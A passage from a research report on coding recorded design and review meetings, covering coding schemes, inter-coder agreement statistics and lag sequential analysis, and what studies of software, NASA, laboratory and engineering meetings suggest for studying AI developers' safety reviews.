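The scheme with 22 categories came from Olson, Olson and colleagues, who used it on ten design meetings from four projects in two organisations. Direct discussion of the design took only 40 percent of the time, taking stock of progress took 30 percent, and pure coordination took about 20 percent. The researchers were surprised that these proportions were very similar across meetings, even though the meetings differed in how many issues they covered. Clarifying ideas took a third of the time, but they had to treat clarification as a label that could overlap with the others, because a person can clarify a design, a plan or a summary.

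D'Astous and colleagues call both this scheme and Stempfle and Badke-Schaub's "flat" because neither separates what a speaker is doing from what they are doing it to. Stempfle and Badke-Schaub's categories do form a tree, with content and process at the top and actions such as "negative evaluation" at the bottom. But each segment gets only one label, from the bottom of the tree, and the higher levels are just totals of the labels below them.

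In one exchange from the software reviews, an engineer guessed at the nature of part of the design, a second engineer rejected the guess, and the first accepted the rejection. A flat scheme would record only a hypothesis, a disagreement and an agreement, so a reader could easily conclude that the engineers had ended up agreeing with the hypothesis when they had dropped it. In a safety review, the same three labels could describe a team that accepted an objection or a team that talked someone out of one.

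In a hierarchical scheme, each move has an activity and a subject, and the subject can be an earlier move. The coder can therefore record that the first engineer accepted the rejection. Moves with a common function, such as settling a disagreement, form an exchange. The exchanges about one topic form a sequence, and the sequences make up the meeting. A researcher can then trace everything people said about one test result.

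Coding a meeting by topic takes a lot of work. D'Astous and colleagues found 148 sequences in their seven meetings, with the help of a document that the engineers went through section by section. Détienne and colleagues warn that identifying topics by hand is slow and difficult, because speakers often don't say what they are talking about, and that the method does not suit a large collection of long meetings. *Applying engineering design ontology for content analysis of team conceptual design activity* (2019) reports that Huet and colleagues also concluded that the method was thorough but time-consuming. Written discussions are easier to code because a reply in a thread is already attached to its topic.

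Flat schemes are good enough for some questions. Olson and colleagues needed only a list of activities to find that the meetings used time in similar ways, and they analysed the structure of the arguments separately. But a researcher who wants to know whether anyone answered a particular objection has to record what each reply was responding to.

### The same recordings, different schemes

Design researchers have tested how much an analysis depends on the analyst by giving many people the same recordings. They have done this at several of the Design Thinking Research Symposia, which began in 1991. The 1994 workshop at Delft was the first to share data. As McDonnell, Lloyd and colleagues recall in their *Introduction* to a book about a later shared dataset, the organisers filmed designers at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, and distributed the recordings to test what protocol analysis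 could and could not do. In 2014 the shared material was conversations in which designers received criticism of their work.

The 2016 symposium was more ambitious. *Designing in the Wild* (Ball and Christensen, 2018) describes how the organisers spent four months following a professional design team working for a car manufacturer that wanted to sell more accessories to Chinese drivers. The organisers filmed more than 150 hours in Scandinavia and Asia, selected about 15 and sent those to research groups, who could use any method. This resulted in 28 symposium papers.

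The papers differ widely. Some researchers studied how the designers used sticky notes. Others used software to measure how closely each sentence related to the ones before it, and looked for sudden changes of subject. Janet McDonnell examined one episode closely and concluded that the team had kept too many possibilities open and chosen options that conflicted with its own constraints. Peter Lloyd and Arlene Oak studied how the designers used stories about imaginary customers to handle conflicting values.

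These findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions, but they show that there is no single correct way to code a recording. If a report stated that 20 percent of a safety review was critical evaluation, the figure would depend on how its authors defined criticism and how they divided the recording into segments. Another team could get 10 percent from the same video without making a mistake. The figure is still useful if the authors publish their definitions and apply them consistently to every meeting.

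All 28 papers also depended on the organisers' choice of 15 hours out of 150. Whoever chooses which safety reviews a company releases would have a similar influence, and careful coding afterwards could not correct for it.

### Do the coders agree?

Two people using the same scheme should get similar results, and researchers test this by having them code some of the same material separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of segments on which they agree, but coders can agree often by chance. If objections are rare, two people who mark almost every segment "no objection" will agree most of the time, even if neither has been paying attention.

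Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives it, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the proportion of segments on which the coders agree and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The table shows two invented cases. In each, coders A and B have gone through 100 segments and decided whether a particular code applies.

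| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 15 | 2 |
| Both say no | 75 | 90 |
| Only A says yes | 5 | 4 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Each coder says yes to the common code for 20 segments and no for 80. By chance, they would both say yes 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and both say no 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, for a total chance agreement of 68 percent. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. With the rare code, each coder says yes only six times, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7 percent. The observed agreement of 92 percent is only slightly higher, so kappa falls to about 0.29.

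Statisticians disagree about whether such a low figure is fair. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Nearly all their shared answers were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When the paper rearranges the data so that the shared answers are evenly split between yes and no, kappa rises to 0.77, although the examiners still agree on 53 eyes. Another criticism, made in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, is that kappa's correction for chance assumes that raters always guess, when two experts may both say "no" because they can see that the answer is no.

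*A Phenomenal Person and Doctor*, a study of thank-you letters to medical staff, supports this criticism. Its two raters agreed on 90 to 100 percent of the material in every category, but kappa was 0.67. The researchers attributed the lower kappa to codes that rarely applied, including one that one rater had used once and the other twice. They preferred a different index, which gave 0.84.

But a different index would not solve the problem with the rare code in the table. Suppose that code is "objects that the evidence of safety is inadequate". Coder A found six objections, and B confirmed only two of them. For the common code, B confirmed 15 of A's 20. If the researcher reported that staff had raised six objections, the number would be right, but four of the six would depend on who did the coding. The 92 percent agreement comes almost entirely from segments that neither coder marked as objections.

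A safety objection may be the rarest thing in a meeting and the most important, so agreement averaged over all the codes is little guide to how well coders agree on objections. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking the figure for each category separately. For rare codes, a researcher should also publish the counts. A third person could also look at every segment that either coder marked, which would take little extra work, since in this example it means ten segments out of 100.

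Actual studies are often less thorough. D'Astous and colleagues had two people code one of their seven meetings and got a kappa of 0.75, which is good. Coding took so long that one researcher coded the other six alone. Gero and Milovanovic had two people code every session and settle their differences, with help from an outside coder if they could not agree. They report average agreement of 80 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common each code was.

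Kappa also requires both coders to judge the same segments, but coders who work directly from video almost never divide it at exactly the same moments. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen describe a common solution, in which one trained person makes all the cuts and others add the codes. They recommend that a second person check the cuts, since the first may have missed a remark by someone who speaks quietly.

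### What tends to follow what

Once the codes are reliable, the researcher can count them, but totals leave out the order of events. Two meetings could each contain 20 objections and 30 pieces of evidence. In one, people might have produced the evidence in response to the objections, and in the other they might have presented it all before anyone objected. Lag sequential analysis can distinguish the two meetings by testing whether one kind of move follows another more often than expected by chance.

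Suppose a researcher has coded 201 moves in a safety review, which makes 200 pairs of neighbouring moves. In 20 of the pairs, the first move is an objection.

| Next move | After any move (200 pairs) | After an objection (20 pairs) | Expected after an objection | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 30 (15%) | 7 (35%) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Clarifying question | 96 (48%) | 10 (50%) | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 74 (37%) | 3 (15%) | 7.4 | −2.1 |

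Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen warn that a common move will often follow an objection simply because it often follows everything. In this meeting, clarifying questions followed half of the objections, but people asked them about half the time whatever had just happened, so that figure doesn't show that objections prompt questions. People offered evidence after only 35 percent of the objections, but that is more than twice the usual rate for evidence.

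The last column measures how far each result is from chance. *Cognitive Differences and the Coding Analysis of the Interaction Behavior Patterns*, a study of innovation teams, gives the formula:

z = (x − m) / √(m(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Here x is the number of times the pair occurred, m is the number expected, p₁ is the share of pairs that begin with the first move, and p₂ is the share that end with the second. For evidence after an objection, the formula gives (7 − 3) / √(3 × 0.9 × 0.85), or about 2.6. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

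That threshold is easy to abuse. A scheme with 22 categories has 484 possible pairs, and about 24 of them would pass by luck alone, so a researcher should decide beforehand which few pairs matter. The method also needs plenty of data. A detailed scheme can produce over a thousand segments an hour, but a rare code may still appear only a handful of times. Three expected cases are too few for much confidence, so in practice the researcher would combine several meetings.

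Stempfle and Badke-Schaub used a similar comparison on their student teams. Two of the three tended to judge a new idea immediately, before analysing it. A researcher could look for the same habit in safety reviews by checking whether people judge a new test result before asking how the team obtained it.

The codes can also identify the speaker. *The Emergence of Employees' Change Readiness for Energy-Conservation Behavior* tested whether particular statements by the person leading a discussion made particular replies from employees more likely. In a safety review, the same test could show whether objections from junior and senior staff were equally likely to get evidence in reply.

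The method uses only the order of the codes, so it doesn't show whether a reply addresses the objection before it. Evidence that comes straight after an objection might concern a different test. The real answer might come 20 minutes later, when the engineer who ran the test in question joins the meeting. Researchers can also count the second or third move after an objection, but that won't reach an answer 20 minutes later. To find it, they need the hierarchical coding, in which the coder has recorded which objection the engineer was answering.

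## What have recordings of engineering review meetings shown?

The closest precedent for recording an AI safety review is the study of software review meetings for which D'Astous and colleagues developed their hierarchical coding. The engineers in these meetings regularly broke a rule of their own review method, and the meeting documents left this out.

### The team and its rules

The four engineers were building a program that simulates business processes. The researchers filmed 15 of their review meetings and analysed seven: two from the start of the project, three from the middle and two from the end. The author of a design sent it to the other three a day or so in advance, and they then reviewed it. The author also chaired the meeting and kept the list of defects.

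Under the team's written method, reviewers were to note defects, not work out how to fix them. Other formal review methods have the same rule, and two earlier studies of evaluation meetings had found that participants did no designing. But in one study a client was in the room, and in the other the engineers were inspecting code, when it was late to reconsider the design. D'Astous and colleagues suspected that designers meeting on their own would behave differently.

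### How the researchers coded a move

The code for a move has up to five parts: the speaker and the move's place in the meeting, whether the move is a request or an assertion, the activity, the subject, and sometimes an attribute. The attribute is usually the criterion the speaker is applying. For example, "M60/EVAL/SOLx/CRIT.F" means that in move 60, engineer M evaluated part x of the design by a criterion of form. Criteria of form include naming and document structure, and criteria of content include reliability and whether the design does what it should.

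The nine activities are managing, introducing, developing, evaluating, hypothesising, informing, justifying, accepting and rejecting. Developing means presenting a new idea in detail. Hypothesising means offering one's own understanding of something, often with "I think" or "maybe".

In the published excerpt, three engineers discuss a section of a design that contains the number 150. The "DEFINE" statements that M mentions give names to values in a program.

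| What happens | Activity | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discussion reaches a new section, though nobody announces it | Introduce | The section | 0 |
| B asks why the 150 is there | Request a justification | The section | 1 |
| M prefers this to 150 DEFINE statements, which the compiler would not check | Justify | The section | 1 |
| C points out that there may be more than 50 error messages | Hypothesise | The section | 1 |
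| M answers that this is only a type of message | Reject | C's hypothesis | 2 |
| C agrees | Accept | M's rejection | 3 |

A move's level depends on its subject. A move about the section itself is at level 1, a move about a colleague's level 1 move is at level 2, and so on. If one engineer calls a design unreliable and another asks what counts as reliable, the question is one level deeper than the claim because it is about the criterion. In a safety review, this rule about criteria would separate an argument about a model's test score from an argument about how high a score the company should tolerate.

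The researchers then grouped the moves into five kinds of exchange. Informing and hypothesising count as "cognitive synchronisation", in which people make sure they understand the design in the same way. Evaluating and justifying count as review, developing as elaborating alternatives, rejecting as resolving conflicts, and managing as management. B's question and M's answer are therefore review, C's remark about error messages is cognitive synchronisation, and the last two moves are a conflict that was resolved in a few seconds.

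### What the engineers did in the meetings

D'Astous and colleagues analysed 127 of the 148 sequences in the seven meetings, leaving out 21 about project management. About two-thirds of the moves introduced a part of the document or discussed it directly. Of the moves at level 1, 41 percent built shared understanding, 38 percent reviewed the design and 21 percent developed alternatives to it. The proportions were similar in all seven meetings. The review category includes justifications as well as judgements of the design, and the judgements made up only 26 percent.

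The 21 percent broke the team's rule, and the researchers used lag sequential analysis to find out why. Engineers who criticised a design often described an alternative immediately before or after, to support the criticism. With matters of form, they often proposed the change without criticising, since proposing a new name for something implies that the old one is bad. D'Astous and colleagues concluded that the rule was untenable because evaluating a design prompts people to redesign it.

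Reviewers of safety evidence would probably do the same. An engineer who thinks a hacking test underestimates a model might say the model should have had ten times as many attempts and better tools. That comment proposes a different test and states the objection in its most specific form. A record showing only that the reviewers accepted the test would omit both the proposal and the objection.

The engineers took their alternatives seriously. About a third of the moves at level 2 concerned alternatives, and in 78 percent of those moves someone was evaluating, justifying or accepting one. The documents that stored the meetings' results did not include the alternatives. D'Astous and colleagues mention this omission in passing but don't count the missing alternatives or trace what became of them, so some may have reached the final design by another route.

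In another 11 percent of the moves at level 2, the engineers explained what a criterion meant or argued about which criteria mattered most, although the method did not ask for either. AI developers have even more reason to have these discussions, because their policies define dangerous capabilities in general terms. For example, somebody at OpenAI has to decide what would count as a new route to severe harm. A coded recording could show whether the reviewers settled this before or after they saw the model's results.

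The engineers seldom judged the content of a design before agreeing on what it meant, so the large share of synchronisation need not have been wasted time. Détienne and colleagues later wrote that people need a shared understanding to review something, and that reviewing it reveals disagreements that send them back to clarifying. A safety review full of basic questions would therefore not necessarily be badly prepared.

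### Who did the talking

In *Quantitative Measurements of the Influence of Participant Roles during Peer Review Meetings*, d'Astous, Robillard and colleagues used the same recordings to compare what people in different roles contributed. One of the four engineers supervised the others' technical work, one was responsible for standards and guidelines, and two were developers with no wider responsibility. The supervisor made 43 percent of the moves about the documents, and the two developers together made 37 percent. Earlier research on small groups found that the most talkative member typically starts 40 to 45 percent of the contributions, so the supervisor's share may be normal for whoever talks most and have little to do with rank.

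Authors made 15 percent of the moves about form but 35 percent of those about content. An equal share among four people would be 25 percent. Authors mostly did not comment on corrections of form, and the researchers suggested leaving these to the standards expert outside the meeting. Authors took a larger part in discussions of content because more than half of the moves there informed people or tested their understanding, and the author was the one who could explain the design.

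Developers were about a third as active when a document had little to do with their own work. The same could easily happen in a safety review that covers both biology and hacking. A list of attendees would then make the results look more closely scrutinized than they were, because a biologist may have had nothing to say about the hacking results.

The engineers also kept daily logbooks, so the recordings can be compared with a form of self-report. In *Types of collaborative work in software engineering*, Robillard and Robillard (2000) analysed logbooks from what appears to be the same project. They found that the coordinator's involvement in meetings and other joint work did not differ significantly from anyone else's, and suggested that the team's small size and democratic structure might explain this. If the coordinator was the person the other paper calls the supervisor, he also made more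 of the moves than both developers combined. The two results are compatible because a logbook entry records how long someone spent in a meeting, not how much they talked, so a reader with only the logbooks would have imagined a more equal discussion.

The logbooks also show that the cameras missed most of the team's work. Formal meetings took up less than 20 percent of working time. Another 41 percent was what Robillard and Robillard call ad hoc collaboration, in which people worked on related tasks in the same room and interrupted each other with questions. The researchers knew little about the content of these conversations. Team members could have discussed an alternative in a review and then again at somebody's desk the next morning, when they weren't being recorded.

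### How much the study can support

All of these results come from one team on one project. *On the use of functional and interactional approaches* (d'Astous, Détienne and colleagues, 2000) acknowledges that the role findings are especially limited, because only one person filled each project role throughout. The recordings cannot separate the effect of being a supervisor from the effect of this supervisor's personality.

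One of the researchers coded six of the seven meetings alone, so the coding was only partly checked. This person knew the project, which must have helped with the technical talk, but presumably also knew that the team expected to find designing in the meetings. The 21 percent figure is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the coder had to decide whether a remark such as "you could use a list here" was a new idea or just a way of explaining a criticism.

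D'Astous and colleagues report percentages of moves, though they sometimes write as if these measured time. In the 25-minute meeting that Robillard and colleagues timed with an earlier version of the scheme, developing was one of the three activities that took up most of the discussion. The engineers D'Astous and colleagues studied may therefore have spent more than 21 percent of their time on alternatives. The three percentages at level 1 add up to 100, so they seem to leave out moves that simply accepted or rejected part of a design. Anyone planning to study safety reviews would want to know how often reviewers reject something outright.

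In the paper on roles, the researchers built a model that predicts how many moves of each kind people in each role will make. They report a chi-square value of 26.4 with 55 degrees of freedom, which they call "99% significant". In this kind of test, a low value means that the predictions are close to the observed counts, so the result indicates that the model fits the data. It is not evidence that any particular role has an effect. The other paper on roles tests for effects at the usual 5 percent level, but such tests normally assume independent observations, and hundreds of remarks by the same four people are not independent.

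The main finding would hold even if the coder was wrong about half of the moves labelled as developing alternatives. The engineers would still have spent about a tenth of their direct discussion on something their method ruled out.

### Code inspections for NASA

Seaman and Basili (1998), in *Communication and Organization*, studied 23 code inspection meetings on a project to build a tool for planning space missions. In a code inspection, a few developers go through a colleague's finished code and report the defects they have found. Most of the project's developers worked for a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, and the rest worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

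Audiotaping was not feasible, so an observer sat in the room, timed each discussion and assigned it to a category on the spot. A second observer joined for about 15 percent of the meetings. The two generally agreed on how long a discussion lasted and who took part, but they agreed on its type only 62 percent of the time. They discussed each difference until they agreed. Seaman and Basili attribute the disagreements to the second observer's unfamiliarity with the project and the categories, which is plausible, but nobody could check this without a recording.

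The stated purpose of the meetings was to record defects the inspectors had already found, but discussing defects took up 26 percent of the time in the six shortest meetings and 39 percent in the six longest. Administration and miscellaneous technical talk took up about two-thirds of the time in the short meetings.

The most useful finding for safety reviews is that inspectors reported fewer than half as many defects when the author was one of the eight developers who worked most with the others. For simple code, the better the participants knew each other, the fewer defects they reported, with correlations of −0.95 for past working relationships and −1 for present ones. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on at most five meetings.

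One of those meetings was the longest of the 23, at 100 minutes. Inspectors found 42 defects, compared with an average of about nine, although the code was short and simple. The code's author worked for NASA, in a building two miles away, while all the inspectors worked for the contractor. Harder scrutiny explains only some of the extra defects, because 14 of the 42 were general problems that had come up at earlier inspections, and the author apparently hadn't heard about them.

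Seaman and Basili considered several reasons why close colleagues might report fewer defects. They might be reluctant to criticise each other or might check each other's code less carefully. They might also have helped to fix the code before the inspection, leaving fewer defects to find. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. A change in requirements forced the developers to rewrite the code before anyone tested it, so nobody learned how many defects the inspectors had missed. Seaman and Basili therefore present their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

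The time inspectors spent preparing suggests that they checked some authors' code less carefully. Their total preparation time ranged from five minutes to 26 person-hours and was unrelated to the size or complexity of the code. But they prepared much less when the author was one of the project's technical leads, and more when someone was having complex code inspected for the first time. Seaman and Basili infer that inspectors decided how carefully to check partly based on the author's reputation, though the leads' code was also simpler than average.

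An AI developer's internal reviewers are also colleagues of the people who produce the evidence. If they behave like these inspectors, a short list of objections could mean either that the evidence was strong or that the reviewers trusted the people who gathered it. Coding the meeting would help distinguish the two by showing how many questions the reviewers asked before they accepted a result.

### What an outsider would have learned from the paperwork

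The documents from the software team's meetings were poor evidence that the engineers had followed their written method. The method told them to check a document against criteria, note its defects and leave the repairs for later. The meeting documents contained no alternative designs, which is consistent with that rule. But the method also told the team what to write down, so the documents might have left out alternative designs even if the engineers had discussed them.

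The NASA project's forms left out a different part of the discussion, the inspectors' disagreements. Inspectors entered a defect only after the group had agreed that it was real. If one inspector raised a problem and the others argued that it was harmless, it did not count as a defect, even if they were wrong. The project also did not record how serious each defect was. The forms showed how many defects a meeting had found, but not whether the inspectors had argued about any of them or whether anyone had left unconvinced. In a safety review, an objection that the majority dismissed might be the most important thing to know about.

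Huet, Culley and McMahon compared the formal records of aerospace design reviews with the meetings themselves. Aerospace companies hold these reviews at fixed points in a product's development. *Making sense of engineering design review activities* (2007) describes three tools for studying them. The first is a scheme for coding transcripts. The second is a template that an observer fills in during the meeting, which avoids slow transcription. The third is information mapping, in which the researchers sorted what people had said into decisions, actions, reasons and lessons learned, then assessed how much of it the formal record had lost.

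Their measures of loss were qualitative and came from case studies, so they don't give a percentage that applies to other companies. But the four categories are useful for thinking about minutes. People who have to carry out an action or comply with a decision will complain if the minutes record it incorrectly. Fewer people depend on a correct account of the reasons for a decision, at least until it turns out badly.

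Better note-taking might not be enough, because people also have to find the notes. *Can Peer Code Reviews be Exploited for Later Information Needs?* (2008), a study of software teams at Microsoft, found that developers explicitly stated the reasons for a design during code reviews, but the company's tools did little to help them keep those reasons or find them again. These teams reviewed code partly in person and partly in writing, so some of the reasons must have been written down from the start.

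D'Astous and colleagues thought a structured record could replace ordinary minutes, which they believed did not reflect the real discussion. In one such system, the team writes down each question, the options it considered and the criteria it used to choose between them. In a safety review, this would preserve a record of the tests that someone proposed and the group rejected. The evidence on these systems is mixed. They can improve reasoning, but they can also get in the way, and they take extra effort.

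A structured record also depends on who writes it. In the software team, that would have been the person whose design was under review, who might have left out a rejected objection as not worth recording, without meaning to mislead anyone. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning goes into the company's own written record. To find out how complete that record is, a researcher would have to compare it with the discussion, as Huet and colleagues did in their study.

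## What have recordings of other engineers and scientists shown?

Huet and colleagues compared meetings with their minutes. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar compared one meeting with the presenting scientist's memory of it.

### A discovery its discoverer couldn't retrace

Dunbar spent a year with four molecular biology laboratories at a large American university. Before a weekly meeting, Dunbar interviewed the scientist who would present results, then recorded the meeting and interviewed the presenter again to find out what had changed. The year's material covered 19 research projects.

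At one of these meetings, a postdoctoral researcher described an experiment on two diseases caused by immune cells, one in the heart and one in the joints. (Dunbar changed the details to keep the laboratory anonymous.) Everyone had assumed that each kind of cell went only to its own organ, but the postdoc had found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how that could happen and, when the postdoc didn't know, asked what the two kinds of cell had in common. The postdoc drew an analogy with a colleague's experiments, and others added inferences. Eventually the group replaced the single mechanism they had all assumed with two, one that lets the cells into an organ and another that starts the disease there, and they shouted with excitement when they realised what they had done.

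A week later, and again after one month, three months and nine months, Dunbar asked the postdoc how the discovery had come about. The postdoc never mentioned the analogies from the meeting, or that the group had done the reasoning together.

The tape shows who said what and in which order, but it doesn't prove that the colleagues' remarks produced the idea, since somebody may have had it already. The postdoc may also have remembered the colleagues' help and thought it not worth mentioning. Even so, anyone relying on the postdoc's account would have been misled. This example involves one person, though Dunbar also found that scientists rarely remembered the analogies from other meetings.

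### Blaming the experiment first

In laboratory experiments, psychologists have often found confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that fits one's hypothesis and neglect evidence that doesn't. Baker (1994), a graduate student of Dunbar's, looked for this bias among working scientists in four meetings of an immunology laboratory. Dunbar reports that the scientists presented 22 expected results and 18 unexpected ones. The presenter's colleagues contributed 23 interactions about the expected results (about one per result) and 176 about the unexpected ones (about ten per result). Presenters also spent far more of their reasoning building theories from the unexpected results than explaining them away.

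A larger count is less flattering to scientists. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings from three molecular biology laboratories. Of 417 results, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. The table shows how the scientists first explained these results, and how they explained the ones that recurred when they repeated the work.

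| Explanation | First time (223 results) | After the result came up again (84 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Something was wrong with the method | 196 (88%) | 33 (39%) |
| The theory needed another look | 27 (12%) | 51 (61%) |

Baker and Dunbar counted passages of reasoning, while Fugelsang and colleagues counted explanations. One puzzling result discussed at length could therefore add many passages to Baker and Dunbar's count. The studies also seem to have used different laboratories, and Dunbar says the immunology laboratory was chosen because it had produced plenty of both expected and unexpected results.

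In interviews, the scientists defended their habit of blaming the method for surprising results by saying that experiments often go wrong for trivial reasons. That is a sensible rule, and they described it accurately, but they could hardly have said from memory how well it worked. They followed up 154 of the 223 surprising results, and more than half of those (84) came up again. Some of the 84 may still have been errors, because a faulty method can produce the same wrong answer twice. Nobody knows how many of the 69 results they did not follow up would also have come up again.

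The researchers infer what scientists believed from the explanations in the transcripts. But a scientist who blames the incubation temperature in front of the head of the laboratory may privately suspect that the theory is wrong.

The same analysis would be useful in a safety review. A coder could count how often staff blame the test when a surprising score is alarming and how often they do so when it is reassuring. If staff questioned mainly the alarming scores, they would be repeating the one-sided follow-up to Anthropic's staff survey.

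### What engineers compare a new design with

The analogies that the postdoc forgot were typical of these laboratories. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and 97 of them compared one piece of biology with another. The other two were used only to explain a point. In one, a scientist dismissed a result as luck by saying that a monkey will eventually type Shakespeare. Popular stories about discovery use much more distant analogies, such as Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. Dunbar suspects that scientists often use these to explain an idea after they have had it.

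The engineers Christensen studied at a medical plastics company drew their analogies from a wider range of sources. Seven transcripts from one subgroup, covering about nine hours, were divided into 7,414 segments, of which 102 contained an analogy. About 55 percent of the analogies came from medical plastics. The others drew on things like zippers, credit cards and Christmas decorations. At one meeting, the engineers needed a container that would hold liquid for a few minutes and then fall apart in water, but most of the plastics they discussed were too durable. One engineer pointed to an envelope and wondered about a paper bag, and soon another said they would make the container out of paper.

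The engineers drew analogies from different sources depending on their purpose. They mostly used other medical plastics to identify possible problems with a new design, and mostly used examples from outside the field to explain an idea to a colleague. To solve problems, they used both kinds.

The engineers also made fewer analogies to things outside their field when discussing a prototype than when discussing a sketch or an idea nobody had drawn yet. Analogies from within the field were about as common with prototypes as with undrawn ideas. The engineers probably would not have noticed this pattern, because it only appears across thousands of remarks.

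The video shows whether a speaker was holding, pointing at or looking at a prototype, but the claim that prototypes narrowed the engineers' thinking is an inference. A team might build a prototype only after settling the questions that call for a wide search. This timing explanation is less likely because the pattern ran in the same direction in earlier and later meetings, and in the first and second halves of meetings. But other explanations remain possible because the engineers decided when to build something.

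People in a safety review would mostly be looking at test results. If the results influence them the way the prototypes seem to have influenced the people in the recordings, reviewers will easily think of ways earlier models failed, but less easily of failures the tests weren't designed to find.

Christensen also used the nine hours to study uncertainty. Segments with hedges such as "probably" or "I guess" were more likely to contain a mental simulation, in which an engineer imagines changing the design and works out what would happen. Christensen suggests that engineers run these simulations to reduce their uncertainty, but concedes that the correlation doesn't prove this. An engineer might also become unsure after imagining the design folding the wrong way.

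### Agreeing on the facts and arguing about what they mean

Counting categories of talk can miss how people change the significance of a test result without disputing it. In *Softening Up the Facts*, Lloyd and Busby examined this at a British firm of about 100 people that was building a machine to fit truck tyres onto wheels. The firm would have to pay compensation if it delivered the machine late.

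The firm did not allow tape recording, so an observer took quick notes at three meetings and filled in the rest from memory. Lloyd and Busby then chose five short excerpts to interpret. The wording of these excerpts is unreliable, which is a serious weakness because the study depends on what people said exactly. But the researchers printed the excerpts, so readers can judge the interpretations for themselves.

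In one excerpt, an engineer reported a successful test. The firm had put more pressure in a tyre without damaging the rim, and had told the customer that the machine would have to be spotlessly clean in production. Nobody questioned the result, but one colleague wanted the warning about cleanliness in writing, and another wanted such warnings in the manual. A third said the firm shouldn't let the customer think it had solved all the problems, and should point out that the test had used the customer's own machine.

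Everyone accepted the test result and discussed what an outsider should conclude from it. Anthropic staff faced a similar question when they had a central estimate of just under two and had to decide what the public report should say.

The engineers treated their schedule in much the same way. They agreed that the new machine was larger and heavier than the last one and unlike any they had built. The manufacturing manager concluded that they needed more time, while a colleague concluded only that the schedule was very tight. In another excerpt, a designer estimated that some drawings would take eight weeks, and a colleague asked whether he could cut two weeks from that "on a heave".

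Lloyd and Busby doubt that engineers are fully aware of this skill. If they are right, an engineer asked about the first meeting would probably have reported the test result and left out the discussion of how to present it. But Lloyd and Busby also guess at motives. They think the colleague who wanted the warning in writing was protecting the firm against a later claim, but he may only have wanted the customer to keep the machine clean.

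The same two researchers also looked for ethical reasoning in material gathered from engineering organisations over seven years. They found it throughout ordinary decisions and argue that concentrating on a few big ones is a mistake. Engineers justified their choices by appealing to consequences, principles and what a good engineer would do. When they reasoned about consequences, they often seemed to be thinking of the consequences for themselves.

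The researchers could observe these justifications but had to infer whether they influenced the choice. They also had to decide which remarks counted as ethical, and engineers might have disagreed. An engineer asked about ethics at work might describe one memorable dilemma and forget many small compromises over cost and time. A researcher who recorded only the last meeting before a model's release could similarly miss earlier decisions about how long to run each test and which odd results to pursue.

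### Disagreements that last a few seconds

The engineers disagreed in every tyre firm excerpt, usually for only a sentence or two. In *Intragroup Conflict Under the Microscope*, Paletz, Schunn and Kim (2011) call such moments micro-conflicts. The term includes simple corrections, such as when one person says a professor is in Building 10 and another says Building 15.

Most research on conflict in teams uses surveys, which Paletz and colleagues consider unsuitable for studying brief disagreements. People soon forget a short disagreement, and if it was friendly they may never have thought of it as conflict. Paletz and colleagues also cite a 1975 study by Staw, which suggested that people rate a group's dynamics differently depending on how well they believe it performed. Members of a safety team could likewise remember their own review differently after learning that the model had caused harm.

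The recordings show the scientists who ran NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers in 2004. Five researchers made 20 visits of three days each and filmed almost 500 hours of work. Later analyses used a small part of the footage. *Uncovering Uncertainty through Disagreement* (2016), for example, covers eleven hours of conversation and 11,861 utterances.

Few of the disagreements involved negative emotion, but those that did were less likely to be resolved quickly. Disagreements about procedure, such as scheduling and who should do what, were more common early in the mission and in the team that ran the Spirit rover, which had technical trouble. The other rover, Opportunity, landed three weeks later, after its engineers had learned from Spirit's problems, and its team found evidence of past water sooner. Paletz and colleagues link the extra disagreements to the Spirit team's early frustrations.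 That is plausible, but with only two teams, differences between their members could also explain the result.

Paletz, Schunn and Kim (2013), in *The interplay of conflict and analogy in multidisciplinary teams*, then examined what the scientists said just before and after they disagreed. Disagreements about the science and about procedure tended to follow analogies to something closely related to the problem, but not more distant analogies. The researchers had expected this, because specialists from different fields often understand a familiar case differently, and an analogy can reveal those differences. They are more likely to share the same idea of something remote from their work. In a safety review, comparing a new model with its predecessor could lead a biologist and a security engineer to disagree, because each would remember different things about the old model.

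Contrary to another of the researchers' expectations, disagreements about the science did not prompt more analogies. The researchers had thought people would use them to defend or explain their positions. Analogies from within a scientist's own discipline tended to follow disagreements about procedure and disagreements that involved negative emotion.

The recordings show only the order of events. A hard problem could prompt both an analogy and a disagreement without either causing the other, as Paletz and colleagues acknowledge. Paletz and Schunn (2012) think the significant links between analogy and conflict are mainly implicit, based on differences in what people know. If they are right, the scientists could not have reported these links, and the researchers had no direct way to check what anyone was thinking.

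### Small samples

All four groups of researchers drew conclusions about how professionals think from very few teams. Christensen estimates that transcribing an hour of recording takes seven to ten hours, so transcribing the Mars footage alone would take roughly 3,500 to 5,000 hours, before any coding. Coding more of the same meetings doesn't increase the number of teams studied. The plastics study has 7,414 segments but covers only one team with five core members.

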